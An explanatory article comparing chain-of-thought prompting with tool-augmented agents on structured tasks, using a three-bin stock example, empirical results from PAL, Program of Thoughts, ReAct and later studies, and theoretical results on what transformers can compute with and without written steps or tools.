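# Chain-of-thought prompting and tool-augmented agents compared on multi-step structured tasks

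## The two approaches and the tasks used to compare them

Chain-of-thought prompting and tool-augmented agents are two ways of having a language model complete a multi-step task. With chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out its reasoning and then its answer in a single response. A tool-augmented agent also writes out reasoning, but it can run a program, query a database or save a file along the way and use the results in later steps. Developers choose between the two when they build software on a language model, and researchers compare them to find out how much a model can do without tools. The choice matters most for tasks that have exact rules and in which one wrong figure makes everything after it wrong, such as keeping stock records or running payroll.

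### The basic terms

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text, called a token, from the text before it. As a rule of thumb, a token is about four characters of English, or three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. The model answers a question by predicting one token, adding it to the text and predicting again. A model with only this training is poor at following instructions, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*, so developers train it further to turn it into an assistant.

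The context window is the maximum amount of text a model can take into account at once, including the question, any documents, tool results and the model's own output. Anthropic's *Context windows* puts the limit for current Claude models at up to a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick* according to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*. Few of the tasks in this field come near that limit, but accuracy and recall fall as the text grows, which Anthropic calls context rot. A single request to one of these million-token models can also produce at most 128,000 tokens of output, including reasoning, so a long calculation can reach the output limit well before it fills the context window.

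A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The simplest way to use one is a single-prompt chain, in which the model responds to one prompt with one chain of thought and uses no tools or further calls. The model's intermediate results exist only as text in the context window, so it must find an earlier figure there to reuse it.

A tool call is a structured request in which the model names a tool and supplies its inputs. Outside software carries out the request and returns the result as text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The calling protocol consists of the request format and the rules for whose turn it is. A model can get this protocol wrong even when it interprets the task correctly. In much of the research, the tool is an interpreter (software that executes program code), usually for Python.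 A Python interpreter returns the same correct product for 4,817 times 392 every time, but a model calculating it in prose may not.

An agent is anything that receives observations from an environment and chooses actions in response. A tool-augmented agent is a language model run in a loop. It reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and continues until it gives an answer. A trace is the full record of a run, including the reasoning, the tool calls and their results.

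Tools also allow external memory, which is data stored outside the model's text, in variables, files or a database, and read back when needed. Once an interpreter has stored a stock count in a variable, the count does not change however much reasoning follows. The model still has to retrieve the right variable at the right moment, and the retrieved value enters the context window like any other text.

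### Where the two approaches came from

Both approaches began as answers to the same weakness. A language model does a fixed amount of computation before each token, so if it has to answer at once, a hard sum gets no more computation than an easy one. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained models to write intermediate steps in a "scratchpad" before answering. They trained models to add numbers of up to eight digits, then tested them on numbers with nine and ten. Models without a scratchpad failed completely on the longer numbers, while accuracy with a scratchpad improved with model size. The researchers also had a model predict the output of small synthetic Python programs by writing out each line as it would run, followed by the value of every variable. After training, this raised accuracy from 20% to 41.5%. But the method needed enough examples. On programs written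 by people, with only 374 tasks to train on, the scratchpad model got 5% right, compared with 10% for the model that answered directly.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced special training with a prompt containing worked examples, usually eight, that spelled out the reasoning. Large models imitated the pattern on new questions. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, GPT-3's score rose from 15.6% to 46.9%, but small models gained nothing. In two control experiments, the model wrote either a row of dots in place of the reasoning or the reasoning after the answer. Both times it scored about the same as with no chain of thought, so extra tokens alone did not account for the gain, and the steps had to come before the answer to help. Plaat, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning with Large Language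 Models, a Survey*, describe later work which found that the instruction "Let's think step by step" could produce the same behaviour without examples.

Some writers distinguish scratchpads from chains of thought. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a scratchpad as a workspace where results persist for reuse, and a chain of thought as a sequence in which values appear but are not managed. The difference is real but small, since both are held in the context window. For a comparison with tools, it matters more that neither method checks whether each step follows from the one before, a limitation the survey also notes.

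Tool-using methods followed within months. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) and *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) both had the model write a program and left the calculation to a Python interpreter. Gao and colleagues made a harder version of GSM8K by replacing one number in each question with a random number of up to seven digits. With the model Codex, chain-of-thought accuracy fell from 65.6% to 23.1%, while PAL's accuracy fell only from 72.0% to 61.2%. They also compared the chain-of-thought reasoning on the original and harder versions of 25 questions. It was nearly identical for 16 of them, which suggests that the failures came mostly from arithmetic errors rather than from choosing the wrong steps.

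*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) had a model alternate reasoning with actions such as looking up a Wikipedia page, a loop that agents still use. With Google's PaLM model, the loop beat chain-of-thought prompting at checking factual claims, 60.9% to 56.3%, but did slightly worse on questions that combine facts from several articles, 27.4% to 29.4%. PaLM is long out of date, so we can infer little about current models from these percentages. The lasting finding is that a tool's value depends on which part of the task was going wrong.

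### Models that reason without being asked

Reasoning models are trained to write a chain of thought without the prompting that researchers had to use in 2022. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is the best-known published account of this training. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. For a preliminary version, R1-Zero, software gave rewards based on whether the final answer was right and the output was in the required format. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with later additions, explains that R1-Zero had no human-written reasoning to copy. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its chains were hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek began the training of the full R1 with several thousand examples of more readable reasoning.

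By late 2026 this kind of reasoning is standard, and on some leading models a developer cannot turn it off. OpenAI's developer guide to reasoning models lists GPT-6.2 Astra among those that reject a request for no reasoning. Anthropic's model comparison page, *Claude Fable 5.1*, describes thinking on Claude Fable 5.2 as adaptive and always on. OpenAI says the chains can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, depending on the problem.

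Tool use is also now built into some models and the services that run them. Claude models can reason between tool calls with no special configuration, according to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*. Anthropic also trains its models on the exact formats of certain common tools, and it runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers. A single request from a developer can therefore trigger several rounds of code execution before the model replies. An evaluator who sends one prompt to a model with code execution switched on has tested an agent, and a write-up that describes only a single prompt can mislead readers. The distinction between writing a program and running an agent is also less clear now, because OpenAI lets its GPT-5.6 models write JavaScript that calls tools and passes results from one call to the next.

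Agents built on current models already use a chain of thought, so people are no longer choosing between reasoning in words and using tools. A fair test of what tools add is to run the same model on the same task with and without them, keeping the amount of reasoning the same. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer an effort setting that controls how much a model reasons, and an agent at high effort may beat the same model without tools at low effort because of the extra reasoning rather than the tools.

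### Structured tasks and what they demand

The comparison is clearest on structured tasks, which have exact rules, a checkable answer, and later steps that depend on earlier ones. Calculating a tax bill is a structured task, but writing a good letter to the tax office is not. Structured tasks require three abilities, and most disagreements about chains and tools are about which of these a test measured.

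Memory is the demand to keep track of the state, meaning the facts that must be right at one step for the next step to be right. In a task used by Wei and colleagues, a coin starts heads up, some people flip it and others don't, and the model has to say which way up it ends. The state is a single fact. Gao and colleagues used a task with a much larger state, a table of penguins with their ages and other attributes, and penguins are added or removed before the question comes.

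Parsing means reading the input into a structure that the later steps can use. When that structure is code, a database query or logic, the translation is called formalization. One task lists a chair, two potatoes, a cauliflower, some tables and other items, and asks for the number of vegetables. The addition is trivial once the model has picked out the vegetables and their quantities. An interpreter doesn't protect against parsing mistakes. If the model leaves out the cauliflower, the program will add the remaining vegetables correctly but return the wrong total.

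Composition means using the result of one step in the next. Chen and colleagues show why it is hard with a simple calculation. If a model gets each addition right 90% of the time, its chance of getting 50 in a row right is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about half of one percent. This assumes that errors are independent and can't be corrected, and a model that checks its work can do better. Results must also be in the form the next step or the final answer requires. In one of their problems, the program correctly finds that two trains meet after 2.05 hours, but the question asks for a time of day. Another step has to convert 2.05 hours to two hours and three minutes and add that to 11 a.m.

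### A running example: three bins

A small warehouse problem contains all three demands and is short enough to check by hand. Three bins start with 20 units in A, 5 in B and none in C. The log reads:

1. Receive 15 units into A.
2. Move 10 units from A to B.
3. Move from B to C as many units as A now holds above 20.
4. Correction: line 1 should have read 12.

The task also requires that, after a correction, the solver replay the log from the start with the corrected figure. The answer is the number of units each bin holds at the end.

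| | A, B, C with 15 received | A, B, C with 12 received |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20, 5, 0 | 20, 5, 0 |
| After line 1 | 35, 5, 0 | 32, 5, 0 |
| After line 2 | 25, 15, 0 | 22, 15, 0 |
| After line 3 | 25, 10, 5 | 22, 13, 2 |

The right answer is 22 in A, 13 in B and 2 in C. The delivery was 3 units smaller than recorded, and with 3 fewer units in A, line 3 moves only 2 units out of B instead of 5, so the correction changes all three bins. Simply subtracting 3 from A at the end gives 22, 10 and 5, which is wrong. This shortcut would have worked if line 3 had been an order to move exactly 5 units.

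The task requires composition because the delivery in line 1 sets the level of A, line 2 lowers it, and the size of the move in line 3 depends on what remains. It also requires remembering more than three running counts, because replaying the log takes the starting levels and the original lines, long after newer figures have replaced them. Parsing the log correctly means reading "now" in line 3 as the level of A at that point. Line 4 edits an earlier entry, although it looks like a new one, and a reader who takes it for a new delivery of 12 ends up with 37 units in A.

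The shortcut's wrong answer is also hard to spot because its bins add up to the correct total of 37 units and its figure for A is correct. A checker who compared only the total, or counted only the bin named in the correction, would pass it. Running code does not rule out this mistake either, since a program that subtracts 3 from A at the end runs without an error and prints 22, 10, 5.

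## How a reasoning chain, a written program and an agent loop work through a task

A model can arrive at the same wrong answer to the bin problem (22, 10 and 5) with any of the three procedures, but the mistake happens at a different point in each.

### A single chain of thought

In a single-prompt chain, each token the model writes depends on everything already in the context window, including any earlier mistakes. In a test, separate software called an answer extractor finds the final answer in the text for marking.

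For the bins, a chain that goes wrong might read:

> Line 1 adds 15 to A, so A holds 35. Line 2 moves 10 to B, so A holds 25 and B holds 15. A is 5 above 20, so line 3 moves 5 from B to C. B holds 10 and C holds 5. Line 4 changes the delivery to 12, so the calculation starts again. A holds 20 + 12 = 32. After line 2, A holds 22 and B holds 15. Line 3 moves 5 from B to C, so B holds 10 and C holds 5. The answer is 22, 10, 5.

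The chain gets all the sums right and restarts the log, as the rule requires. But at line 3 it copies the 5 from the first pass, although A is now only 2 above 20. The old figure is still in the context window, and nothing marks it as out of date.

In 2022, prompts for a single reasoning chain relied on worked examples to get the model to write out its steps. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, tested whether such examples still help, using three small models from 2024 and the GSM8K maths problems. Mathstral-7B, a maths model, got 83.8% right from the question alone and at most 74.2% when the prompt included examples from GSM8K's training set. Adding "Let's think step by step" with no examples gave 86.1%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, did need some prompting. It got 67.3% from the question alone and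 81.4% with the step-by-step instruction, but examples from the training set did no better than the instruction.

Pushkin and colleagues think that examples distract a model that can already reason, because it also has to imitate their style and format. Mathstral scored up to 85.5% with examples it had written itself, almost as much as with no examples, which supports this explanation. These are small models on an easy test, so the effect may not be the same size in current models.

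The same experiments show how much the answer extractor can matter. With one worked example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 3.0% when the extractor looked for the answer in the dataset's own format, and 86.9% when the researchers prompted the model to give just its final number. Someone comparing a chain with an agent could mistake a gap like that for a difference in reasoning.

Another choice is how much the model should reason. More reasoning leaves room for checking, but models don't always use it well. In *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026) made models reason for longer before writing code. Twice per problem, they replaced the marker that ends a model's reasoning with a word such as "wait" or "let", which made the model continue. They tested this on six types of symbolic task. With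 "wait", Qwen3-8B improved on none of them. With "let", it rose from 20.0% to 23.2% on optimisation problems but fell from 58.4% to 57.0% on search problems. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B improved on all six with either word. Inserting a word is a cruder method than the effort setting on a commercial model, so these results are only indirect evidence about that setting. They do suggest testing more than one level of effort before blaming a failure on the lack of tools.

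### Several chains and a vote

A developer can also run the same prompt many times and take the most common answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced this method. The method requires a temperature above zero, so that the model sometimes picks a less likely next token and the chains differ. Software then counts only the final answers. With Google's PaLM model, a vote over 40 chains raised the GSM8K score from 56.5% to 74.4%, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

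Voting works when the chains' mistakes are scattered. Suppose each chain has a 70% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that at least two out of three are right is 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 78.4%, and the chance that a majority is right approaches 100% as the number of chains grows. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* points out that a vote can succeed even if only 30% of chains are right, as long as the wrong ones disagree with each other, because the right answer only has to be more common than any single wrong one.

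Adding chains can lower accuracy when many of them make the same mistake, so the guide is also wrong to claim that accuracy always improves with more chains. The bin problem makes a shared mistake likely. If 40% of chains give the correct answer of 22, 13, 2, half give 22, 10, 5, and the rest give various other answers, a vote over 40 chains is right only about a quarter of the time, compared with 40% for a single chain. A bigger vote does worse still.

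Voting also does little if the right answer rarely comes up. Gao and colleagues found that a 40-chain vote raised the score of Codex, OpenAI's 2021 code model, from 65.6% to 78.0% on GSM8K. On FinQA, a set of questions about company financial reports, Chen and colleagues found that a 40-chain vote raised Codex's score only from 40.4% to 44.4%. They blame miscalculation with large numbers, often in the millions. A single program scored 64.5% on FinQA without voting.

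### A program written once and run

PAL and Program of Thoughts, the two methods from 2022, have nearly the same design. The prompt usually contains a few example questions, each paired with a program that solves it. PAL's examples leave out the answers so that the model writes only a program. The model writes a program for the new question, an interpreter runs it once, and the output is normally the final answer. The output isn't returned to the model, so the model can't revise the program if the result looks strange.

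For the bins, a correct program takes only a few lines:

```python
def replay(received):
    a, b, c = 20, 5, 0
    a += received                 # line 1
    a, b = a - 10, b + 10         # line 2
    moved = max(a - 20, 0)        # line 3
    b, c = b - moved, c + moved
    return a, b, c

print(replay(12))                 # line 4: 12, not 15
```

The program prints (22, 13, 2). It avoids the chain's mistake of reusing an old 5 because it calculates `moved` from the value of A when line 3 runs. The model had to translate the rule for corrections into code, and the interpreter did the calculations.

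Much of the benefit comes from running the program. When Gao and colleagues had Codex write the Python and then state the answer itself, without an interpreter, it got 23.2% on GSM8K, compared with 72.0% for PAL. The program's variable names and steps also matter. When Chen and colleagues replaced the meaningful variable names in their examples with single letters, accuracy fell from 71.6% to 60.2%. When they asked for a single equation instead of a series of steps, it fell to 45.8%. So the program is also a chain of thought, in which the names and the order of the steps help the model keep track of the problem. The model must also be good enough at coding. With text-davinci-001, an early OpenAI model that was weak at coding, Gao and colleagues got better results from an ordinary chain of thought.

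Program of Thoughts beat chain-of-thought prompting by an average of about 12 percentage points across eight datasets, five of maths word problems and three of financial questions. Codex averaged 68.9% with programs and 56.7% with chains. The gain was about 8 points on several of the datasets and 24 on FinQA. Chen and colleagues also tried keeping the chain and correcting its arithmetic with a calculator. On GSM8K this raised the score only from 63.1% to 65.4%, while a program reached 71.6%. GPT-4, a stronger model, still improved with programs, from 92.0% to 97.2% on GSM8K and from 58.2% to 74.0% on FinQA. All of these models are now old, so the figures are best treated as historical results.

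Voting narrowed PAL's lead over chains on the easier problems. With 40 samples each, PAL reached 80.4% on GSM8K and chains reached 78.0%, so the lead shrank from 6.4 points to 2.4. Extra sampling could provide most of the interpreter's benefit there, but it required running the model 40 times.

Programs still fail when the model misunderstands the task. Chen and colleagues went through 198 wrong answers on TAT-QA, a dataset of questions about financial tables and text. In 47% the program had picked out the wrong values, in 33% its logic was wrong, and in 15% both were. (The remaining 5% were actually correct.) The shortcut of subtracting 3 from A at the end is a logic error, and as a program it looks like this:

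```python
a, b, c = 20, 5, 0
a += 15                           # line 1
a, b = a - 10, b + 10             # line 2
moved = max(a - 20, 0)            # line 3
b, c = b - moved, c + moved
a -= 15 - 12                      # line 4: 3 fewer arrived
print(a, b, c)
```

The program runs without an error and prints 22 10 5. The faulty chain gave the same answer, so someone who saw only the two answers couldn't tell that one came from a stale figure and the other from a misread instruction.

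*Python is Not Always the Best Choice* (Luo, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example from a real test. The question asks for the date one year before the last day of the first quarter of 2008. A Python program subtracts 365 days, but 2008 was a leap year, so the result is off by one day. Programs in R and JavaScript subtract a year directly and get the right date. The researchers therefore had models write programs in five languages and vote on the answer. With GPT-3.5, this averaged 77.4% over five types of task, compared with 72.8% for a vote over five Python programs. On the date questions the score rose from 47.7% to 58.5%, although five programs in R alone did just as well. Changing language helps when the mistake comes from a quirk of the language, but a model that has misread the rule for corrections can still write the same mistake in all five.

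### Which part of the work improves

A program separates deciding on the steps from carrying them out, two jobs that a chain mixes together. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) first established where chains help, then used this separation to find out why.

"To CoT or not to CoT?" collects 1,218 comparisons between chain-of-thought prompting and direct answers from 110 papers. Chains added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on maths and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8% with chains and 56.1% without. A task counted as symbolic if it has a natural and widely agreed formal system behind it, as arithmetic does and common sense doesn't. The paper's own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared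 in the question or the model's response.

Sprague and colleagues next had models write a formal plan for maths and logic problems, usually a Python program or a set of logical statements. The model then answered straight from the plan, worked through it in a chain of thought, or handed it to a solver, which is software that executes the plan exactly. Most of the improvement over a direct answer came from working through the steps rather than from having a plan, and the solver did this better than a chain in most settings. They call the chain "a poor (but universal) approximation" to a solver. They also scored the solver fairly strictly. If it couldn't read a plan, they marked the answer wrong, or guessed at random if the question was multiple choice.

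Later work largely agrees about where chains help. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) tested three models from 2024 without built-in reasoning. On most of the tests, it limited direct answers to 32 tokens to stop the models from working anything out in writing. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the models could write a chain.

| Test | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 32B |
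|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | +68.0 | +59.9 | +53.9 |
| MATH (competition maths) | +67.5 | +58.6 | +55.4 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | +4.6 | +2.5 | +2.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.0 | +3.3 | +0.8 |
| HumanEval (writing Python functions) | −28.7 | +9.1 | +23.2 |

In the tests, direct answers became less accurate as problems needed more dependent steps, while accuracy with a chain stayed about level. That fits the explanation that chains help by carrying results from one step to the next. The science and knowledge results are less clear evidence because, as Kurtulush acknowledges, the models may have seen those questions in training. In the HumanEval row, the same prompt hurt the smallest model and helped the largest, which is a reason not to treat "code" as one category.

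Reasoning chains can also lower accuracy. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, lists learning an unstated grammar, describing faces and learning rules with exceptions among the tasks where this happens. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) also cites tasks on which o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, did up to 36.63% worse than its zero-shot counterpart. *When does Chain-of-Thought Help* (2026), a theoretical paper, offers a partial explanation. It treats reasoning as a series of uncertain moves between states, and finds that a chain helps most when the same rule applies at every step, and that errors in individual steps affect how much of that benefit remains.

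### The agent loop

Unlike a program written once, an agent can respond to what its tools return. Before the loop starts, the software puts each tool's name, purpose and inputs in the context window. When the model writes a tool call, the software pauses the model, runs the tool and adds the result to the context window. The model then continues.

Bai, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, write one turn of this loop as h′ = h + c + r, where h is the text so far, c is the code the model writes and r is the result of running it. The model then works from the new text, h′. The formula doesn't remove old results, so an agent can mistakenly use an outdated figure as easily as the chain above did.

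Software can miss a model's tool call. Some systems run the model's code only if a particular marker follows it, so code without the marker never runs. Bai and colleagues instead run any complete block of code as soon as it appears. Missed calls of this kind are failures of the calling protocol, and a later section covers their effects.

In ReAct, the 2022 method that popularised the loop, a model answering questions from Wikipedia could only search for a page, look up a phrase on that page, or finish with an answer. Between actions it wrote "thoughts", which had no effect outside the text but could break down the question or pick out a fact to use next. Yao and colleagues read 50 correct and 50 incorrect runs each for ReAct and for chain-of-thought prompting. Made-up facts or reasoning caused 56% of chain-of-thought failures and none of ReAct's. But reasoning errors, including getting stuck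 repeating the same steps, caused 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% of chain-of-thought failures. Searches that returned nothing useful caused another 23% of ReAct's failures.

ReAct and voting over reasoning chains worked best together. If ReAct had no answer after seven steps, the researchers used a vote over 21 chains instead. This scored 35.1% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that combine facts from several articles, compared with 27.4% for ReAct alone and 33.4% for the vote alone. The researchers also tried the reverse, starting with the vote and turning to Wikipedia only when fewer than half the chains agreed. This was the best method for checking factual claims, at 64.6%.

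Researchers dispute how much the thoughts contributed. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) examined ReAct in planning tasks such as AlfWorld, a text game set in a house, and found that ReAct's performance came from prompt examples that closely resembled the task, not from alternating thoughts with actions. Small changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, affected performance. This weakens the case that ReAct makes a model plan better, but the loop still has the more basic advantage of letting the model obtain a fact or a calculation it didn't have.

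Suppose an agent with a Python tool works through the bin log. It runs lines 1 to 3 and gets back 25, 10 and 5. Then it reads in line 4 that the delivery was really 12, and runs the three lines again with the new figure. The result depends on whether the interpreter starts afresh at each call or keeps its variables. *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that keeps them, to save models from repeating code. With that kind of interpreter, the agent must first set the bins back to 20, 5 and 0. If it forgets, the replay starts from 25, 10 and 5 and ends at 27, 13 and 12. This mistake is easy to catch because the bins now hold 52 units and only 37 exist. An agent that checks the total can go back and fix it, which a program written once can't do.

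If each call can run only one tool once, an agent might need 400 calls to process a 400-line log. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (2024) proposed CodeAct, in which each action is a piece of Python code. One action can loop over the whole log, store the counts in variables and pass one tool's output to another without the model copying it. CodeAct did as well as or better than text or JSON calls for most of the models tested. It raised the success rate by up to 20 percentage points and needed up to 30% fewer actions.

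### Training models to mix reasoning with code

A model that can use an interpreter doesn't necessarily use it well. When Li and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 access to Python, it wrote code on only about half of 100 maths problems. Starting its reasoning with a sentence about using Python raised this to 90%, but the model still often did long calculations by hand before turning to code, and often checked Python's arithmetic by hand afterwards. For 30 problems, the researchers inserted hints at the points where this happened, for example that there was no need to doubt Python's calculations. They still wanted the model to check the code's logic. A smaller version of R1 trained on these examples used about 30% fewer tokens with similar accuracy.

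Reinforcement learning lets a model learn for itself when code helps. In *ReTool* (2025), an influential example, the model first learns from written examples of reasoning with code. One replication, *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees* (2026), used 2,000 of these examples and a prompt telling the model that it could write Python selectively and would get the output back. In the second stage, the model practises on problems with a working interpreter and earns a reward when its final answer is right. After this stage, ReTool's responses were about 40% shorter, and the model used code earlier and sometimes corrected its own programs. When Payoungkhamdee and colleagues applied the method to Qwen3-8B, its average on three maths tests was 52.1% after the written examples and 74.0% after reinforcement learning.

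The text of a run includes the interpreter's output, which the model didn't write. Bai and colleagues and Li and colleagues both leave that output out of the training calculation, so that the model learns to write good code rather than to predict what the interpreter will return.

Models trained to write long chains have complicated the 2024 finding that solvers beat chains. On three sets of competition maths problems, Bai and colleagues compared their code-writing model with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model of similar size without tools. The reasoning model scored 44.7% to the code-writing model's 34.4%, but wrote about eight times as much text. Among the larger models that Li and colleagues tested on five maths benchmarks, their best tool-using model averaged 81.8%. Without tools, the model they had started from averaged 77.5%, and QwQ-32B, a different reasoning model, averaged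 82.2%. These models had different training, so the comparisons can't isolate the effect of the interpreter. Competition maths is also a poor match for stock records, because finding an approach to a maths problem can be harder than carrying it out. In Bai and colleagues' tests, code helped little with geometry problems. Still, the results show that by 2025 a long chain could match an agent on some hard problems, though the agent could often use much less text.

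Even after training, code that runs is weak evidence of a right answer. Bai and colleagues looked at 960 responses to competition problems. Among the wrong ones, 36.0% contained only code that ran without errors. The researchers believe that such code misled the model into accepting the output and no longer checking, though their count doesn't prove this. Their counts imply that the answer was right about 49% of the time when all the code in a response ran, and about 26% of the time when some of it failed. An error message at least gives the model a reason to look again, which it doesn't get from code that runs without errors, such as the bin program that prints 22 10 5.

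## What each approach can compute in principle

Even a model with ideal weights, which would never miscopy a figure or misread a log, could not solve some problems if it had to answer immediately. Other problems would require more text than it could write. Theorists study these limits by treating the model as a mathematical machine and asking which problems it could solve with inputs of any length.

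### Answering at once

Most large language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes every position in the text at the same time, and each position draws on earlier ones through attention. A longer input adds work within each layer but doesn't add layers. The model can therefore perform only a limited number of operations between reading the question and producing a token if each operation needs the result of the one before.

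*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) compares transformers with circuits of simple logic gates. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and majority (whether more than half of the inputs are 1). The class TC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits can solve when the longest path from input to output stays the same length as the input grows. Under the usual assumptions, a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰.

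The coin task from Wei and colleagues is in TC⁰, because the answer depends only on whether the number of flips is odd, and a circuit can count all the flips at once. Tracking five cups through a long series of shuffles is probably outside TC⁰, since each shuffle acts on the order left by the previous one. This is uncertain because nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, though most theorists believe it is.

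### What written steps add

Each written token lets the network run again from the first layer, with its own last result as input. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds. They compared the transformer with a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which has a finite set of internal states and reads and writes symbols one at a time on an unlimited tape. TIME(r(n)) is the set of yes-or-no problems that a Turing machine can solve in about r(n) steps, where n is the length of the input. CoT(r(n)) is the set that some transformer can solve by writing about r(n) tokens first. When r(n) is at least n, they found that

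TIME(r(n)) ⊆ CoT(r(n)) ⊆ TIME(r(n)² + n²).

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second, and the last bound ignores logarithmic factors.

The left half holds because one written token can represent one step of the machine by recording the machine's state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The transformer does not store the tape, so to find the symbol now under the machine's head, it adds up the past moves, finds the most recent step at which the head was in the same place, and reads what the machine wrote then. The faulty chain in the bin problem got a similar lookup wrong when it reused an old 5.

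The right half limits what a chain can compute. Each new token depends on all the earlier text, so a Turing machine needs roughly n + r(n) steps to simulate one token and roughly (n + r(n))² to simulate the whole chain. A chain therefore can't solve a problem that would take the machine much more time than that.

The number of steps makes a large difference:

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
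|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Little or nothing more |
| About n | At least everything that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can solve |
| Any polynomial in n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems in P |

The result in the last row requires running the model a polynomial number of times, which Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge is probably impractical for a large model. Imitating a Turing machine can also be inefficient. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), which uses a different model of transformer reasoning, derives an upper limit on the number of tokens needed to decide whether a string has more 1s than 0s. The limit is of order n³ when derived from a machine with one reading head and n² from a machine with two. A circuit can decide this with a single majority gate.

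### Longer chains solve more problems

In November 2026, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that longer chains can always solve something new. If r(n) is at least n and grows reasonably smoothly, then for every ε above zero,

CoT(r(n)) ⊊ CoT(r(n)^(1+ε)),

where ⊊ means that the second set contains everything in the first and something more. With r(n) = n² and ε = 0.01, for example, there is a problem that a transformer can solve with about n^2.02 tokens but not with about n². A bigger model can't make up the difference, since CoT(r(n)) already covers transformers of every fixed size.

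A rough version follows from Merrill and Sabharwal's result. A Turing machine can solve in r³ steps any problem a transformer can solve with r tokens. Computer scientists have known since the 1960s that Turing machines can solve more problems in r⁹ steps than in r³, and a transformer can imitate r⁹ steps with r⁹ tokens. A transformer can therefore solve more problems with r⁹ tokens than with r.

To narrow that gap, Le and colleagues used padding. They assumed, for contradiction, that r^(1+ε) tokens could solve nothing more than r tokens. For any problem that a transformer can solve with r^(1+2ε) tokens, they added a run of meaningless stars to the end of each input. The work stays the same but the input is longer, so relative to the new length the work counts as only r^(1+ε). By the assumption, some transformer can then solve the padded problem with just r tokens. Another transformer can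 take the original input, write the stars itself and continue in the same way, using r^(1+ε) tokens in all. So r^(1+2ε) tokens solve nothing more than r^(1+ε) either. Repeating the argument doubles the extra exponent each time until the number of tokens passes r⁹, which contradicts the rough version.

The theorem proves that such problems exist but doesn't identify a practical one. It also leaves open what happens with chains shorter than the input, and whether a smaller increase than r^ε would be enough. But it implies that no fixed rule of thumb, such as ten tokens for each token of input, is enough for every structured task.

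In these results, the transformer's numerical precision can grow with the length of the text. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, proved that one fixed transformer with fixed precision can't do arithmetic on arbitrarily long expressions. They also showed that changing one token in a text of length N changes the output of an L-layer transformer by at most a constant times (ln N)^(L−1)/N, which shrinks towards zero as N grows. In a long enough calculation, one digit therefore has too little influence to change the next token reliably. Because the constant depends on the model, the proof doesn't show at what length a real model would start to fail. An agent built from fixed-precision transformers, a memory and simple tools doesn't have this limit, and can compute anything a Turing machine can.

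### What Lin and Xu proved about tools

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, give two theorems on what an interpreter adds if a long enough chain of thought can already solve every problem in P.

A model could in theory write almost any text, but most texts have a negligible chance of appearing, so Lin and Xu count only runs whose probability is at least some threshold ε. They argue that, for some threshold and some family of problems, this set is strictly larger when the model has a tool. The proof uses a random oracle, an imaginary box that returns a random string of m bits for each new input and the same string whenever that input is repeated. A model with access to the box can retrieve the string, while a model without it has only a 1 in 2^m chance of producing the right one.

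No amount of reasoning could replace the oracle, because no procedure generates its answers. The proof therefore applies better to tools that supply missing information, such as a stock database or a search engine, than to an interpreter. Lin and Xu describe the oracle as an idealised hash function, like the SHA-256 function used in cryptography, but a real hash function is a published procedure that a model could in principle work through in writing. (A later section covers an experiment with one such function, MD5.) The argument that adding a tool never removes anything the model could already do also has a gap. It assumes the model can choose not to use the tool, but a model that calls a tool on half of its runs has only half as much probability left for runs without one, so some of those runs could fall below the threshold.

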